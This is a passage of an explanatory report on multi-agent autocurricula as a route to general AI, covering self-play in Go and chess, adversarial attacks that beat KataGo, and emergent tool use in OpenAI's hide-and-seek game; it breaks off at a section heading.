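# Multi-agent autocurricula as a route to general artificial intelligence

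## The argument that agents learning together can produce general intelligence

A multi-agent autocurriculum is a sequence of new challenges that learning programs create by adapting to one another. A simple case is a chess program that trains against a copy of itself. Each time one copy improves, the other faces a harder opponent that nobody had to design. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, at the AI company DeepMind, introduced the term in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019). They suggested that the same process among species and human societies helps explain how intelligence arose in nature, and that AI research could use it. Some researchers see autocurricula as a possible route to general artificial intelligence, roughly AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of tasks. Others expect the agents to become superb at one game without being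 able to do anything else.

The argument also raises the question of what character agents develop when they learn together. They may acquire cooperative skill, the ability to reach joint gains with others, including those they never met in training. They may instead acquire exploitative skill, the ability to gain at another agent's expense by finding and using its weaknesses. An agent can have either skill without the other, and the choice of game strongly influences which one it develops.

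### Agents, rewards and games

An agent, in this field, is a program that observes its surroundings, acts, and learns from the results. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which it chooses actions. A driver's policy, for example, might include "brake when the light is red". A reward is a number the designer assigns to an outcome, such as +1 for winning a game of chess and −1 for losing. Reinforcement learning trains the agent by trial and error, making actions that led to reward more likely. Formally, the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁, … are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

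*Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) points out that the usual mathematical model of such a task treats the environment as fixed while the agent interacts with it. An agent that has mastered a fixed task has no further reason to improve, which is why, according to *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025), training a single agent so rarely produces one that can do many things. A curriculum, a sequence of tasks that directs learning, delays the point at which learning stops. For example, the agent might begin in a small maze and move on to a large one, though somebody still has to build the mazes.

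An agent's environment may include co-players, which are partners or opponents in the same game. If they learn too, the environment each agent faces keeps changing. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines the game theory terms for this situation. A best response is the policy that gets the highest reward against a given set of co-players. For example, the best response to someone who always plays rock is to play paper. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, playing each move a third of the time.

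A Nash equilibrium can be worse for every player than another possible outcome. In the survey's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two suspects each choose whether to confess or lie. If one confesses and the other lies, the confessor serves one year and the liar eight. If both confess, they serve seven years each, and if both lie, they serve two. Confessing saves a suspect one year whatever the other does, so mutual confession is the only Nash equilibrium, although both suspects would prefer that both lie.

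Chess is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Two fishing crews who share a lake also play a mixed-motive game, since both want the stock to last and each wants the larger catch. The Prisoner's Dilemma and the fishing game are also social dilemmas, in which each player gains by defecting but all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate.

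Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, observe that two-player zero-sum games give agents no opportunity to learn cooperation, because there are no joint gains. Such games are also unusual. Of the 144 two-player games with two options per player, distinguished only by how each player ranks the outcomes, the great majority contain some common interest. Machine learning research has nonetheless leaned towards conflict. Dafoe and colleagues found that around 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers went to work on games of conflicting interest, against 2% in economics papers. This is partly for mathematical convenience. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy guarantees at least a certain result however the opponent plays, which provides a clear training target. Most of the celebrated results come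 from such games, so they are likely to show exploitative skill more often than cooperative skill.

Self-play is the simplest way to give an agent a learning co-player. The agent trains against current or past copies of itself, as when a backgammon program plays both sides. Self-play works best when strategies are transitive, meaning that a policy that beats another policy also beats every policy the other one beats. In many games, strategies are non-transitive and beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. A learner that always switches to the best response to its last strategy will go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock.

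### The "problem problem"

Leibo and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to adapt to a diverse set of complex environments. By that measure, an agent alone in one environment can become only so intelligent, because it has nothing left to learn once it has found the best policy there. Raising that limit requires more environments, and more varied ones.

Researchers in the late 2010s were doing this with three-dimensional simulators. Their agents learned to navigate mazes, forage over rough ground and pass tests of memory and visual search borrowed from psychology. Building each new world took about as much work as designing a video game. Leibo and colleagues call this the "problem problem", the engineering problem of generating large numbers of interesting environments to learn in.

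They illustrate the solution with the game of Go. Suppose one player has to surround as much territory as possible with black stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. The best strategy is to place stones all along the edge. A learner will eventually find it, and further practice will then teach it nothing. Now suppose a second player puts down a white stone after each black one. White's stones and the areas they enclose block black's expansion. The board is the same size and the aim is still largely to enclose territory, but the dull puzzle has become Go, which has occupied millions of people for thousands of years.

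The example works only if white also learns, because black's task keeps changing only when white responds to what black has learned. If white always replied in the same way, black would face another fixed puzzle, harder than the first but still with a limit on how much black could learn from it.

On this view, the problem problem has the same solution in nature. When any species evolves something new, it changes the environment that other species must adapt to. Early photosynthesising organisms released oxygen into the atmosphere, which made possible all the later organisms that depend on oxygen for energy. Human culture likewise keeps producing new rules, and people must keep adapting to them just to avoid falling behind.

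### How co-players produce new tasks

The basic unit of the theory is what Leibo and colleagues call a challenge, which is a change in how well one policy does compared with others. Suppose that a column player gets the same payoff from either of two strategies as long as the row player sticks to strategy A. The column player has no reason to learn until the row player switches to strategy B and the two options start to give different payoffs. A curriculum is a sequence of such changes, and an autocurriculum is a sequence that the learners themselves bring about. A challenge can also be pleasant. For example, an animal that drifts to an uninhabited island may find that foraging habits that failed on the crowded mainland now work.

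A reinforcement learner normally faces a trade-off between exploiting the best policy it knows and exploring actions that look worse but might prove better. Exploration is hard because an agent can only reinforce what it has done at least once, and complicated, useful behaviours hardly ever turn up by chance. Leibo and colleagues describe a second way to reach new situations when agents learn together, which they call "exploration by exploitation". An agent follows the policy that currently seems best, without deliberately exploring. Its co-players adapt and make that policy less effective, and as the agent continues to pursue reward, it enters situations it has never seen.

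The mechanism depends on two kinds of learning. A player must choose a strategy, such as whether to attack or defend, or to cooperate or defect. It must also learn to carry out that strategy by combining elementary actions. A goalkeeper may know to dive left but lack the footwork to do it. Each time the co-players' choices change which strategy is best, the learner faces a new problem of execution. According to the theory, innovation occurs when this succession of problems leads a learner to abandon a mediocre technique it would otherwise have kept indefinitely.

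Leibo and colleagues sort challenges by source. An exogenous challenge comes from a rival at the same level, as when a chess opponent changes openings or a predator gets faster. An endogenous challenge comes from conflict among the parts of a collective. Cancer cells multiply at the expense of the body, and herders who share a pasture may each add animals until the grass is gone. To meet such a challenge, many members of the collective have to change their behaviour together, usually through an institution such as a rule with penalties, and maintaining the institution then poses another dilemma. External competition can also help to reduce internal conflict, as when competition between ant colonies favours those whose workers cooperate.

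Leibo and colleagues treat cooperation and competition as equally important sources of new tasks, though people often associate "autocurriculum" only with arms races. One of several evolutionary accounts they mention is the theory of Machiavellian intelligence, which holds that human brains grew because our ancestors needed to manipulate ever cleverer companions.

### Four claims

The argument contains four separate claims. Leibo and colleagues do not divide it this way. This report introduces the division because evidence for one claim is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

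1. Challenge: agents that learn together keep setting each other new tasks.
2. Accumulation: the skills they learn build on one another and do not merely cycle.
3. Generality: the skills transfer, which means that training on one task improves performance on others, including tasks outside the game.
4. Route: a process of this kind can reach general intelligence at a cost that somebody could actually pay.

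The 2019 paper's best-argued claim is that agents learning together create new challenges for each other. The Go example illustrates this, and the paper explains that each agent's best response shifts as the others change their strategies. But the claim holds only under certain conditions. In games with few strategies, Leibo and colleagues expect learners to approach an equilibrium, where new challenges stop appearing.

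Leibo and colleagues openly doubt that progress in an autocurriculum will accumulate. The same underlying challenges may keep returning, as in rock-paper-scissors, even if the details of execution differ each time. The autocurriculum then "endlessly chases its own tail", in their phrase. Self-play can suffer in the same way when an agent forgets how to beat its earlier selves, so practitioners keep old versions as opponents. Leibo and colleagues also raise a more serious problem from biology, which is that the mechanism is not special to humans. Competition and cooperation have generated challenges throughout the animal kingdom for hundreds of millions of years, yet only one species builds rockets, so something besides challenge must be at work.

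Their candidate is long cultural memory, and they describe two feedback loops that might have used it. In the first, a growing population competes for limited resources, which prompts inventions, and people copy the inventions that help them survive. The population then grows further, and a larger population is less likely to lose a technique because the only craftsman who knew it died. In the second, a larger group gives people more opportunities to break its norms. Groups punish violent people, sometimes by killing them, and over many generations aggression becomes rarer. Greater tolerance allows better communication and eventually language, which makes it easier to spread reputations and coordinate punishment, so institutions can also build on one another.

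This remedy is plausible as an account of human history, but it changes the argument, because changing co-players now explain only why agents keep searching, and their progress depends on memory. An experimenter applying the theory would need to build both, and Leibo and colleagues list how to set up such loops in a computer among their open questions.

Self-play in Go provides much less evidence about generality. "Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction" defines intelligence in terms of diverse environments, whereas self-play in Go only produces new positions within one game. The paper answers "Perhaps not" to its own question of whether the mechanism is sufficient. It also leaves open whether autocurricula can generate challenges diverse enough to solve the "problem problem", the difficulty of supplying agents with enough suitable tasks.

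The main support for the last claim, that the process could reach general intelligence affordably, is the analogy with evolution. Evolution produced human minds, and arms races were part of it. But so were changing climates, habitats across a whole planet and billions of years, and nobody can rerun that history without the arms races to see what difference they made. The 2019 paper gives no estimate of cost. It presents the whole argument as a hypothesis, and its firmest conclusion is that a research programme which copies only individual abilities, such as memory and planning, is probably incomplete.

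### Where the idea came from

The ideas behind the argument are much older than the word "autocurriculum". Self-play goes back at least to Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959. In biology, Richard Dawkins and John Krebs analysed arms races between and within species in 1979. The standard example is cheetahs and their prey, which put pressure on each other to run faster. In 1994 Karl Sims applied the biological idea to simulated creatures whose bodies and behaviour both evolved through competition. A year later Gerald Tesauro described TD-Gammon, a program that trained by self-play and became the first to compete with human experts at backgammon.

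Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) then made the first half of the modern argument in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, two years before Leibo and colleagues named it. They remark that a trained agent's skill normally depends on the complexity of its environment, but that competition removes this dependence because the opponent supplies the complexity. Self-play also provides what they call a perfect curriculum, because an opponent of equal strength offers the right level of difficulty to an agent of any strength.

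They tested this with simulated bodies, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid with 17 powered joints, in contests that included sumo wrestling and penalty kicks. The reward was 1,000 points for a win and minus 1,000 for a loss. An untrained humanoid cannot even stand, so for roughly the first 10–15% of training the agents also received small rewards for actions such as staying upright and moving forward. The experimenters gradually reduced these to zero, leaving only the reward for the contest's result. The agents learned to block, duck, tackle and feint, although they received no specific reward for any of these. One sumo wrestler learned to charge, and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring.

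Humanoid wrestlers that trained only against the latest version of their rival won 25% of their bouts against agents trained in other ways, while those that trained against a random selection from the more recent half of its history won 63%. The team also tested whether skills transferred to a new task by pushing a humanoid trained at sumo with simulated wind, which it had never encountered. Under the weakest wind it stayed up for 372 steps on average, compared with 179 for an agent that had learned to walk alone. Under the strongest wind the figures were 123 and 95. The sumo agent did transfer some skill, but wrestling, unlike walking, is largely practice in staying upright when pushed. The result therefore shows transfer to a closely related task and is little evidence of generality.

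Bansal and colleagues made a narrower claim than the 2019 argument. They studied only competition and left cooperation to future work. They proposed a method for training physical skills and did not offer a theory of intelligence.

### Later versions and their disagreements

Jeff Clune, then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, published the sharpest objection within months of the 2019 paper, though he shares its ambition. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) argues that researchers should stop trying to build general AI piece by piece and instead look for an "AI-generating algorithm" that learns how to produce it. The algorithm would have to discover the neural networks' design, their learning procedure, and the environments they learn in. He too cites evolution as an existence proof that a simple algorithm can produce general intelligence.

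Clune writes that no amount of self-play in Go or virtual football will produce an agent that can drive, write poetry or do science, because everything in those worlds except the agents stays fixed. A cleverer opponent poses harder versions of the same problem, but the rules determine which problems can arise. Of the four claims, Clune accepts the one about challenge but rejects the one about generality when the environment is fixed.

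Clune's alternative is to let an algorithm invent the environments. He describes POET, a system that he and colleagues built around simulated obstacle courses. It begins with one easy course and one agent that learns to run it. When the agent does well enough, the system copies the course with small changes, such as a wider gap or a higher stump, and keeps the copy only if it is neither too hard nor too easy for the current agents. The agent that does best on the new course then starts training on it. The system also transfers agents between older courses, and a transferred agent often gets past a point where the previous one was stuck. POET's new tasks come from a generator of environments, whereas Leibo and colleagues relied on co-players. POET is limited as well, because its generator can only make obstacle courses, and Clune looks forward to generators that could make any environment.

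He is also more open than Leibo and colleagues about how much computation his approach might need. Natural evolution used "unfathomable amounts of computation", and an AI-generating algorithm might need orders of magnitude more than was available in 2019. He predicts that researchers will find shortcuts that reduce this requirement, but he presents the prediction as a bet.

Leibo returned to the subject with new collaborators in *No agent is an island* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2023), which restates the "problem problem" as a shortage of data. Large models are limited by the human-made record they learn from. A program trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment could not have predicted its result, which helped lead physicists to quantum mechanics. To go further, a system must generate data that are both new and worth learning from. The goal is what the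 paper calls compounding innovation, in which each discovery creates the conditions for the next.

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues differ from the 2019 paper mainly in expecting less from competition. They report that in two-player zero-sum games, the variety of useful policies shrinks as skill rises, until only a few strategies remain that beat each other in a cycle. The agents then stop having new experiences. The researchers conclude that compounding innovation appears to be possible only outside such games, and they propose three sources for it. The first is living among many rivals, who push each other out of established habits. The second is lasting relationships between individuals, which allow reciprocity and learning by imitation. The third, taken from evolutionary biology, is "major transitions", in which separate units combine into a larger one, as single cells did in the first animals.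 The larger unit then shapes its members' experience so that cooperation benefits them. Human language and cumulative culture belong to this third category.

Each of the three mechanisms can stall. Imitation takes less effort than invention, so a population of imitators may stop inventing. Members of a tightly organised collective tend to become simpler over time, as cells and worker ants have, and simpler members probably innovate less. The authors concede that each mechanism alone has brought only partial success in artificial systems, and that multi-agent algorithms still failed at compounding innovation when they wrote. They think combining all three is more likely to work, but they did not build a system that does so. Their paper adds support for the view that cooperation matters, but it also weakens the case for self-play in the games where self-play has done best.

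A year later Edward Hughes, a co-author of the original argument, helped to define "new tasks without end" precisely. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) imagine an observer who watches a system produce a sequence of items, such as the successive policies of an agent in training, and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items. The system is novel if, for every t and every later item T, there is a still later item T′ with a larger expected error ℓ(t, T′). It is learnable if seeing more items always reduces the expected error, so that the expected value of ℓ(t′, T) is smaller than that of ℓ(t, T) whenever t′ lies between t and T. A system is open-ended for that observer if it is both novel and learnable.

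Both halves of the definition are necessary. A television showing random static stops being novel once the observer has learned that it is static. A television that keeps jumping to arbitrary channels stays surprising, but the observer learns nothing about the next channel. A population that cycles through rock, paper and scissors also fails the test, because an observer who has watched one full cycle can predict the rest. The definition therefore distinguishes accumulation from mere change, which the 2019 paper could do only by example.

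An agent can keep accumulating new strategies without becoming generally intelligent. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as open-ended for human observers because its successive policies kept surprising expert players, and later policies still beat players who had learned from earlier ones. Yet AlphaGo could only play Go, because the narrow rules that made its search manageable also limited what it could find. Hughes and colleagues write that this kind of self-play cannot by itself discover science or technology that combines ideas from distant fields.

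Hughes and colleagues describe foundation models, large networks trained on vast collections of human text and images, as general but not open-ended. A model that learns from a fixed dataset will eventually stop surprising an observer who can model the same data. They therefore propose combining foundation models with an open-ended search process, which the models would steer towards things that humans find interesting. Their plan includes interaction among several learning agents as one source of change within reinforcement learning, alongside self-improvement, automatic task generation and evolutionary algorithms. Much of the variety in this 2024 proposal comes from existing human writing, whereas the 2019 proposal relied on co-players to supply it.

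## Go: what self-play learned and the gaps it left

In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go entirely by playing against itself. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had learned to predict the moves of human experts before turning to self-play. One of them beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and knew only the rules of the game, so it is a cleaner test of what agents can learn from each other than its predecessors were.

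### The training loop

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a program with two parts, a neural network and a search procedure. The network takes in a board position and outputs a pair (p, v), neither of which is useful at the start of training. The first, p, is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move, and v is a forecast of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

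Before each move, the program uses Monte Carlo tree search to run 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. At every step of a simulation, it picks the move with the highest value of Q + U. Q is the average forecast from earlier simulations that included the move. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. The bonus directs the search to the moves with the highest P first, but it shrinks each time a move is tried, so the search soon shifts from moves with poor results to others. The search then converts its counts into a new list of probabilities, π, with the highest probabilities for the moves it tried most often.

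This new list is usually better than p because it comes from looking ahead. If the network gives a move a probability of 5% but simulations that begin with it turn out well, the search will keep returning to that move, and π might give it 40%.

The program plays a whole game in this way, choosing the moves of both sides from π. Each position then gets a label z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the quantity

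l = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²,

where the sum runs over the possible moves a. The squared term penalises wrong forecasts of the result. The sum penalises the network for giving low probability to moves that the search preferred, and the last term keeps the parameters small, which discourages the network from memorising its data. The improved network guides the search in the next games. Because the search now starts from better guesses, it finds better moves, and the network again has something to learn.

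The opponent in self-play is a copy of the program, so it is always of suitable strength. A beginner who plays only champions loses every game and cannot tell from the results which moves were good. Two copies of one program each win about half the time, and a slightly better move can decide the game.

Progress comes from the search as well as the opponent, because the search gives the network a training target better than its current policy. Search also makes the program stronger during play. The final AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

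### What AlphaGo Zero learned

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games, it beat that version by 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games. It won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a program that had used human data and beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

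The researchers also trained a network of the same design on human games. Although this network was better at predicting human experts' moves, AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

Three hours into training, AlphaGo Zero concentrated on capturing stones, as human beginners do. By 19 hours its play took account of territory and of which groups of stones would survive. It also rediscovered several joseki, the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later dropped some of them. At 47 hours its most frequent corner sequence was common in professional play, but later it more often played a variation that human players had not known.

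This is fairly good evidence for accumulation. AlphaGo Zero's strength rose smoothly, without the oscillations that earlier research had led people to expect, even as particular habits came and went. Leibo and colleagues infer that the program gave up old patterns because self-play had shown them to be inferior. It did not always learn things in the order people do, though. Ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, are among the first things people learn in Go, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

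### Three games, three networks

DeepMind introduced AlphaZero in December 2017 and described it in full a year later. It applied almost the same method as AlphaGo Zero to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. It dropped two features specific to Go, the use of the board's symmetries and the assumption that no game ends in a draw. In AlphaGo Zero's training, a new network had to win 55% of its games against the best previous one before it could generate further games, whereas AlphaZero always used the latest network.

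In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues report that AlphaZero trained for about 9 hours on chess, 12 hours on shogi and 13 days on Go. These times were short partly because 5,000 specialised processors generated the games. In 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It won 91.2% of its shogi games against the champion program Elmo. In Go it won 61% of its games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for the same number of steps, not the stronger 40-day version. As in Go, it discovered the common human chess openings for itself, and it later stopped playing some that it had favoured in mid-training.

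AlphaZero used the same algorithm and network architecture, and nearly all the same settings, for every game. But Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game from random parameters, so nothing AlphaZero learned about chess helped it with Go. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a program can be both general and strong, which is true of its design. But the claim of generality in the autocurriculum argument is about transfer between tasks, and AlphaZero provides no evidence of that. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaZero* (2018) by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, acknowledged the wider problem that AI systems with very high skill often fail on "even slightly modified tasks".

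### Average strength and exploitability

An Elo rating summarises how a player does against a particular set of opponents, while exploitability measures how badly it does against its worst possible opponent. Let u(σ, π) be the average payoff to an opponent σ against policy π, and let u* be the opponent's expected payoff when both sides play perfectly. The exploitability of π is the maximum of u(σ, π) over all opponents σ, minus u*.

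Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. Against opponents who choose at random, this player breaks even, as a perfect player would. An opponent who always plays paper gains 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 points per round, but a tournament among random players would never reveal this weakness.

Go has around 10¹⁷² possible states, so nobody can test a program against every possible opponent. Researchers instead train an attacker against a fixed copy of the program, called the victim. The victim is at least as exploitable as the attacker's results show.

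*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) introduced such attacks on simulated humanoids trained by self-play, the sumo wrestlers and other athletes that Bansal and colleagues had created. The attackers won reliably with movements that looked random and uncoordinated. These movements produced unusual activity in the victim's network, and the victim then acted badly. Further training protected a victim against one attacker, but the researchers could find another by repeating the method. However, these humanoids were not very skilled, and a stronger agent might not have had this weakness.

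### Beating KataGo without playing well

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which trains much as AlphaZero did. Their attacker played against a frozen KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. During its search it could query KataGo's network to predict replies, but it had no access to the network's parameters. The attacker began with random play and would have lost every game to the finished program, so the team started it against early versions of KataGo and moved it to stronger ones as it improved.

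One attacker exploited the scoring rules. It got KataGo to pass while the attacker's stones still stood inside KataGo's territory. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game, and its stones cancelled KataGo's points there. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The team closed the loophole with a hand-written rule about passing and trained a new attacker.

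The new attacker wins by capturing stones, without relying on the scoring rules. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker forms a small group, KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones, and the attacker then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

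This cyclic attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than any human. Even at 10 million simulations, which take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, the attacker won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, but people can use the strategy without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) notes that the strategy is simple enough to teach.

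The attacker is a poor Go player. Tony Wang, a novice, beat it convincingly, according to the project's page *Human games*. KataGo's networks beat professionals, professionals beat novices, a novice beats the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. Some theorists had expected Go to become more transitive as skill increased, so a cycle that includes a superhuman program is surprising. The attacker's skill is also almost purely exploitative. Because Go is a zero-sum game, neither program could have learned to cooperate by playing it.

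The exact sequences of moves worked poorly against other programs. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. But Pelrine also beat Leela Zero by hand, and others have used the attack on several more programs, so the weakness is not unique to KataGo.

### Why self-play can miss a simple trap

A self-play program trains only on positions that its own policies reach, so errors in the network's forecasts for other positions don't raise the loss l and go uncorrected. A commenter on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum post about the attack, estimates that large rings of this kind arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. To handle them correctly, the network would probably need a more complicated way to judge whether a group is safe, so it gains little by learning one.

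Self-play makes this worse. The error is exposed only if one side heads for a ring because its network predicts a capture. When both sides use the same network, the side that could capture the ring also evaluates it as safe, so it doesn't attempt the capture. A copy is a convenient opponent because it is equally skilled, but it also has the same blind spots.

Certain idealised forms of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, which nobody can exploit. But a practical program has a limited network, plays a finite number of games, and does not search all possible strategies for the best response to itself. Wang and colleagues expect self-play to remove the weaknesses that are easy to discover. The ring is easy to exploit once someone has pointed it out, but the program was unlikely to find it by chance.

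### Attempts to close the gap

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested whether this defence and two others would hold against attackers trained to defeat them.

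| Defence | Simulations per move by the victim | Wins by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Training from attack positions (KataGo, December 2023) | 512 | 91% |
| Same network, different attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training from attack positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Same network, same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Same network, attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
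| Different network architecture | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% result came from a new kind of attack, in which KataGo needlessly gave up two stones and the rule against repeating an earlier board position then prevented it from recapturing. The attacker used only 6% as much training computation as KataGo. All the other attacks in the table were variations on the ring.

For the nine-round defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker to beat the current victim and training the victim to resist it. This is a small autocurriculum, and skills did accumulate. Later victims generally beat all the earlier attackers, and later attackers beat the earlier victims. Yet a new attacker that had never met the intermediate victims, trained with less than 5% of the victim's training computation, still beat the final victim in 81% of games at 512 simulations. It failed at 4,096 simulations,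 so the defence had some value. The various rings look much alike to a human and are equally easy to defend against, but the victim learned to handle each variation it met without learning the general idea.

Tseng and colleagues also tested whether the network's architecture caused the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board and might therefore have trouble tracking a long ring. They trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached top human strength but was still vulnerable to the cyclic attack. They consider self-play a likely remaining cause, although they do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would withstand the attack.

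Strong average play and good worst-case play are different goals, and defenders of these programs can fairly reply that AlphaZero's method was built for the first. Wu told Scientific American that the best Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". The attacks do not undo AlphaZero's victories. But the two goals should be unusually compatible in Go, since Tseng and colleagues point out that there is no fundamental trade-off between them and a perfect player would achieve both. The weakness also concerns something that people can explain to a novice, so a high rating is poor evidence that a program has learned the concepts a human of similar strength would have.

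After well over a year of further training, the May 2024 network still lost most of its games to a new cyclic attacker. A commenter under *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* had called the finding "a curiosity at best" and expected such training to remove the weakness. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might yet produce a secure program, but in their nine-round experiment the attackers took 18 times as much computation as the defence. It would help to find weaknesses with less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such method, MADRID, which looks for situations that expose an agent's errors without training an attacker. Another option is to train the agent against a varied population of opponents instead of a single copy of itself, with some opponents trained specifically to exploit it, as DeepMind did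 for the video game StarCraft II.

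## Hide-and-seek: tool use that was never directly rewarded

In Go, players always place single stones on the same grid, however strong they become. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) built a game in which players could rearrange the playing area itself. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* describes how two teams of simulated agents, rewarded only for hiding or seeking, learned to build shelters, climb ramps and put each other's tools out of reach. Leibo and colleagues had introduced the term "autocurricula" six months earlier.

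### The game and the training

The arena is a square floor in a physics simulator. For each game, a program generates a new layout of fixed walls and rooms and scatters movable boxes and ramps among them. Each team has one to three agents. An agent is a round body that can move in any direction, turn, grab an object in front of it, and lock that object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. A game lasts 240 steps. The seekers cannot move for the first 96, a preparation phase in which the hiders can run away or move boxes and ramps.

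Rewards begin when the preparation phase ends. At each step, every hider receives +1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite. Agents also receive a penalty if they go too far outside the play area. The reward does not depend directly on boxes or ramps, so a hider learns to drag a box into a doorway only because doing so has led to more time out of sight.

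Agents receive the positions and speeds of things in their line of sight and within a cone in front of them, as numbers rather than camera images. They also have a ring of sensors that measure the distance to the nearest obstacle. Hiders and seekers share one set of policy parameters, but each agent acts on its own observations and memory. Agents trained with separate networks also went through all six stages described below, though they needed more games.

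The training algorithm, proximal policy optimization, makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected, and it limits how far one update can change the policy. The expectation comes from a second network, the value function, which forecasts future reward. During training, this centralised value function receives information about the whole arena, including things hidden from the agent. A hider behind a box may not see a seeker coming round the corner, but the value function can take the seeker into account, so its forecast is a better standard for judging the hider's action. The agents don't need the value function once training is over.

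### Six strategies

Baker and colleagues identify six stages. The counts below are running totals of games played, and the last count comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

1. **Running and chasing.** The agents begin with random movements. The hiders learn to run away and the seekers learn to pursue them.
2. **Shelters (about 25 million games).** The hiders push boxes together or against walls during the preparation phase and lock them. Seekers that can only chase are now stuck outside.
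3. **Ramps (about 100 million).** The seekers push a ramp up to the shelter, climb it and jump in, so a well-built shelter no longer protects the hiders.
4. **Ramp defence (about 110 million).** The hiders first drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there. This seems to deprive the seekers of their only tool.
5. **Box surfing (about 380 million).** The seekers bring a box to a locked ramp, climb from the ramp onto the box, and ride the box to the shelter.
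6. **Box defence (about 458 million).** The hiders lock all the boxes during the preparation phase, and the seekers have nothing left to ride.

These results are strong evidence for the challenge claim, that agents learning together keep setting each other new tasks. The ramps were in the arena from the first game, but seekers gained little from climbing them until the hiders began to build shelters. Once the seekers learned to climb the ramps, the hiders had a reason to move them. The researchers had expected ramp defence to be the last stage and did not foresee box surfing.

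The skills also accumulated, at least in part. Hiders in the sixth stage still build shelters, and they prepare for threats that did not exist in the second stage. The reward alone would not reveal this progress. *AutoDIME* (Kanitscheider and Edwards, 2022) plots the hider reward in a smaller version of the game. It rises when hiders build shelters, falls when seekers use ramps, and rises again when hiders take the ramps away. A hider team may score about the same at two points in training even though its later opponents are far more capable. The researchers instead track progress by measuring how far the ramps move. If ramps move during the preparation phase, when only hiders can touch them, the hiders have probably learned ramp defence.

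### How much training it took, and how reliably it worked

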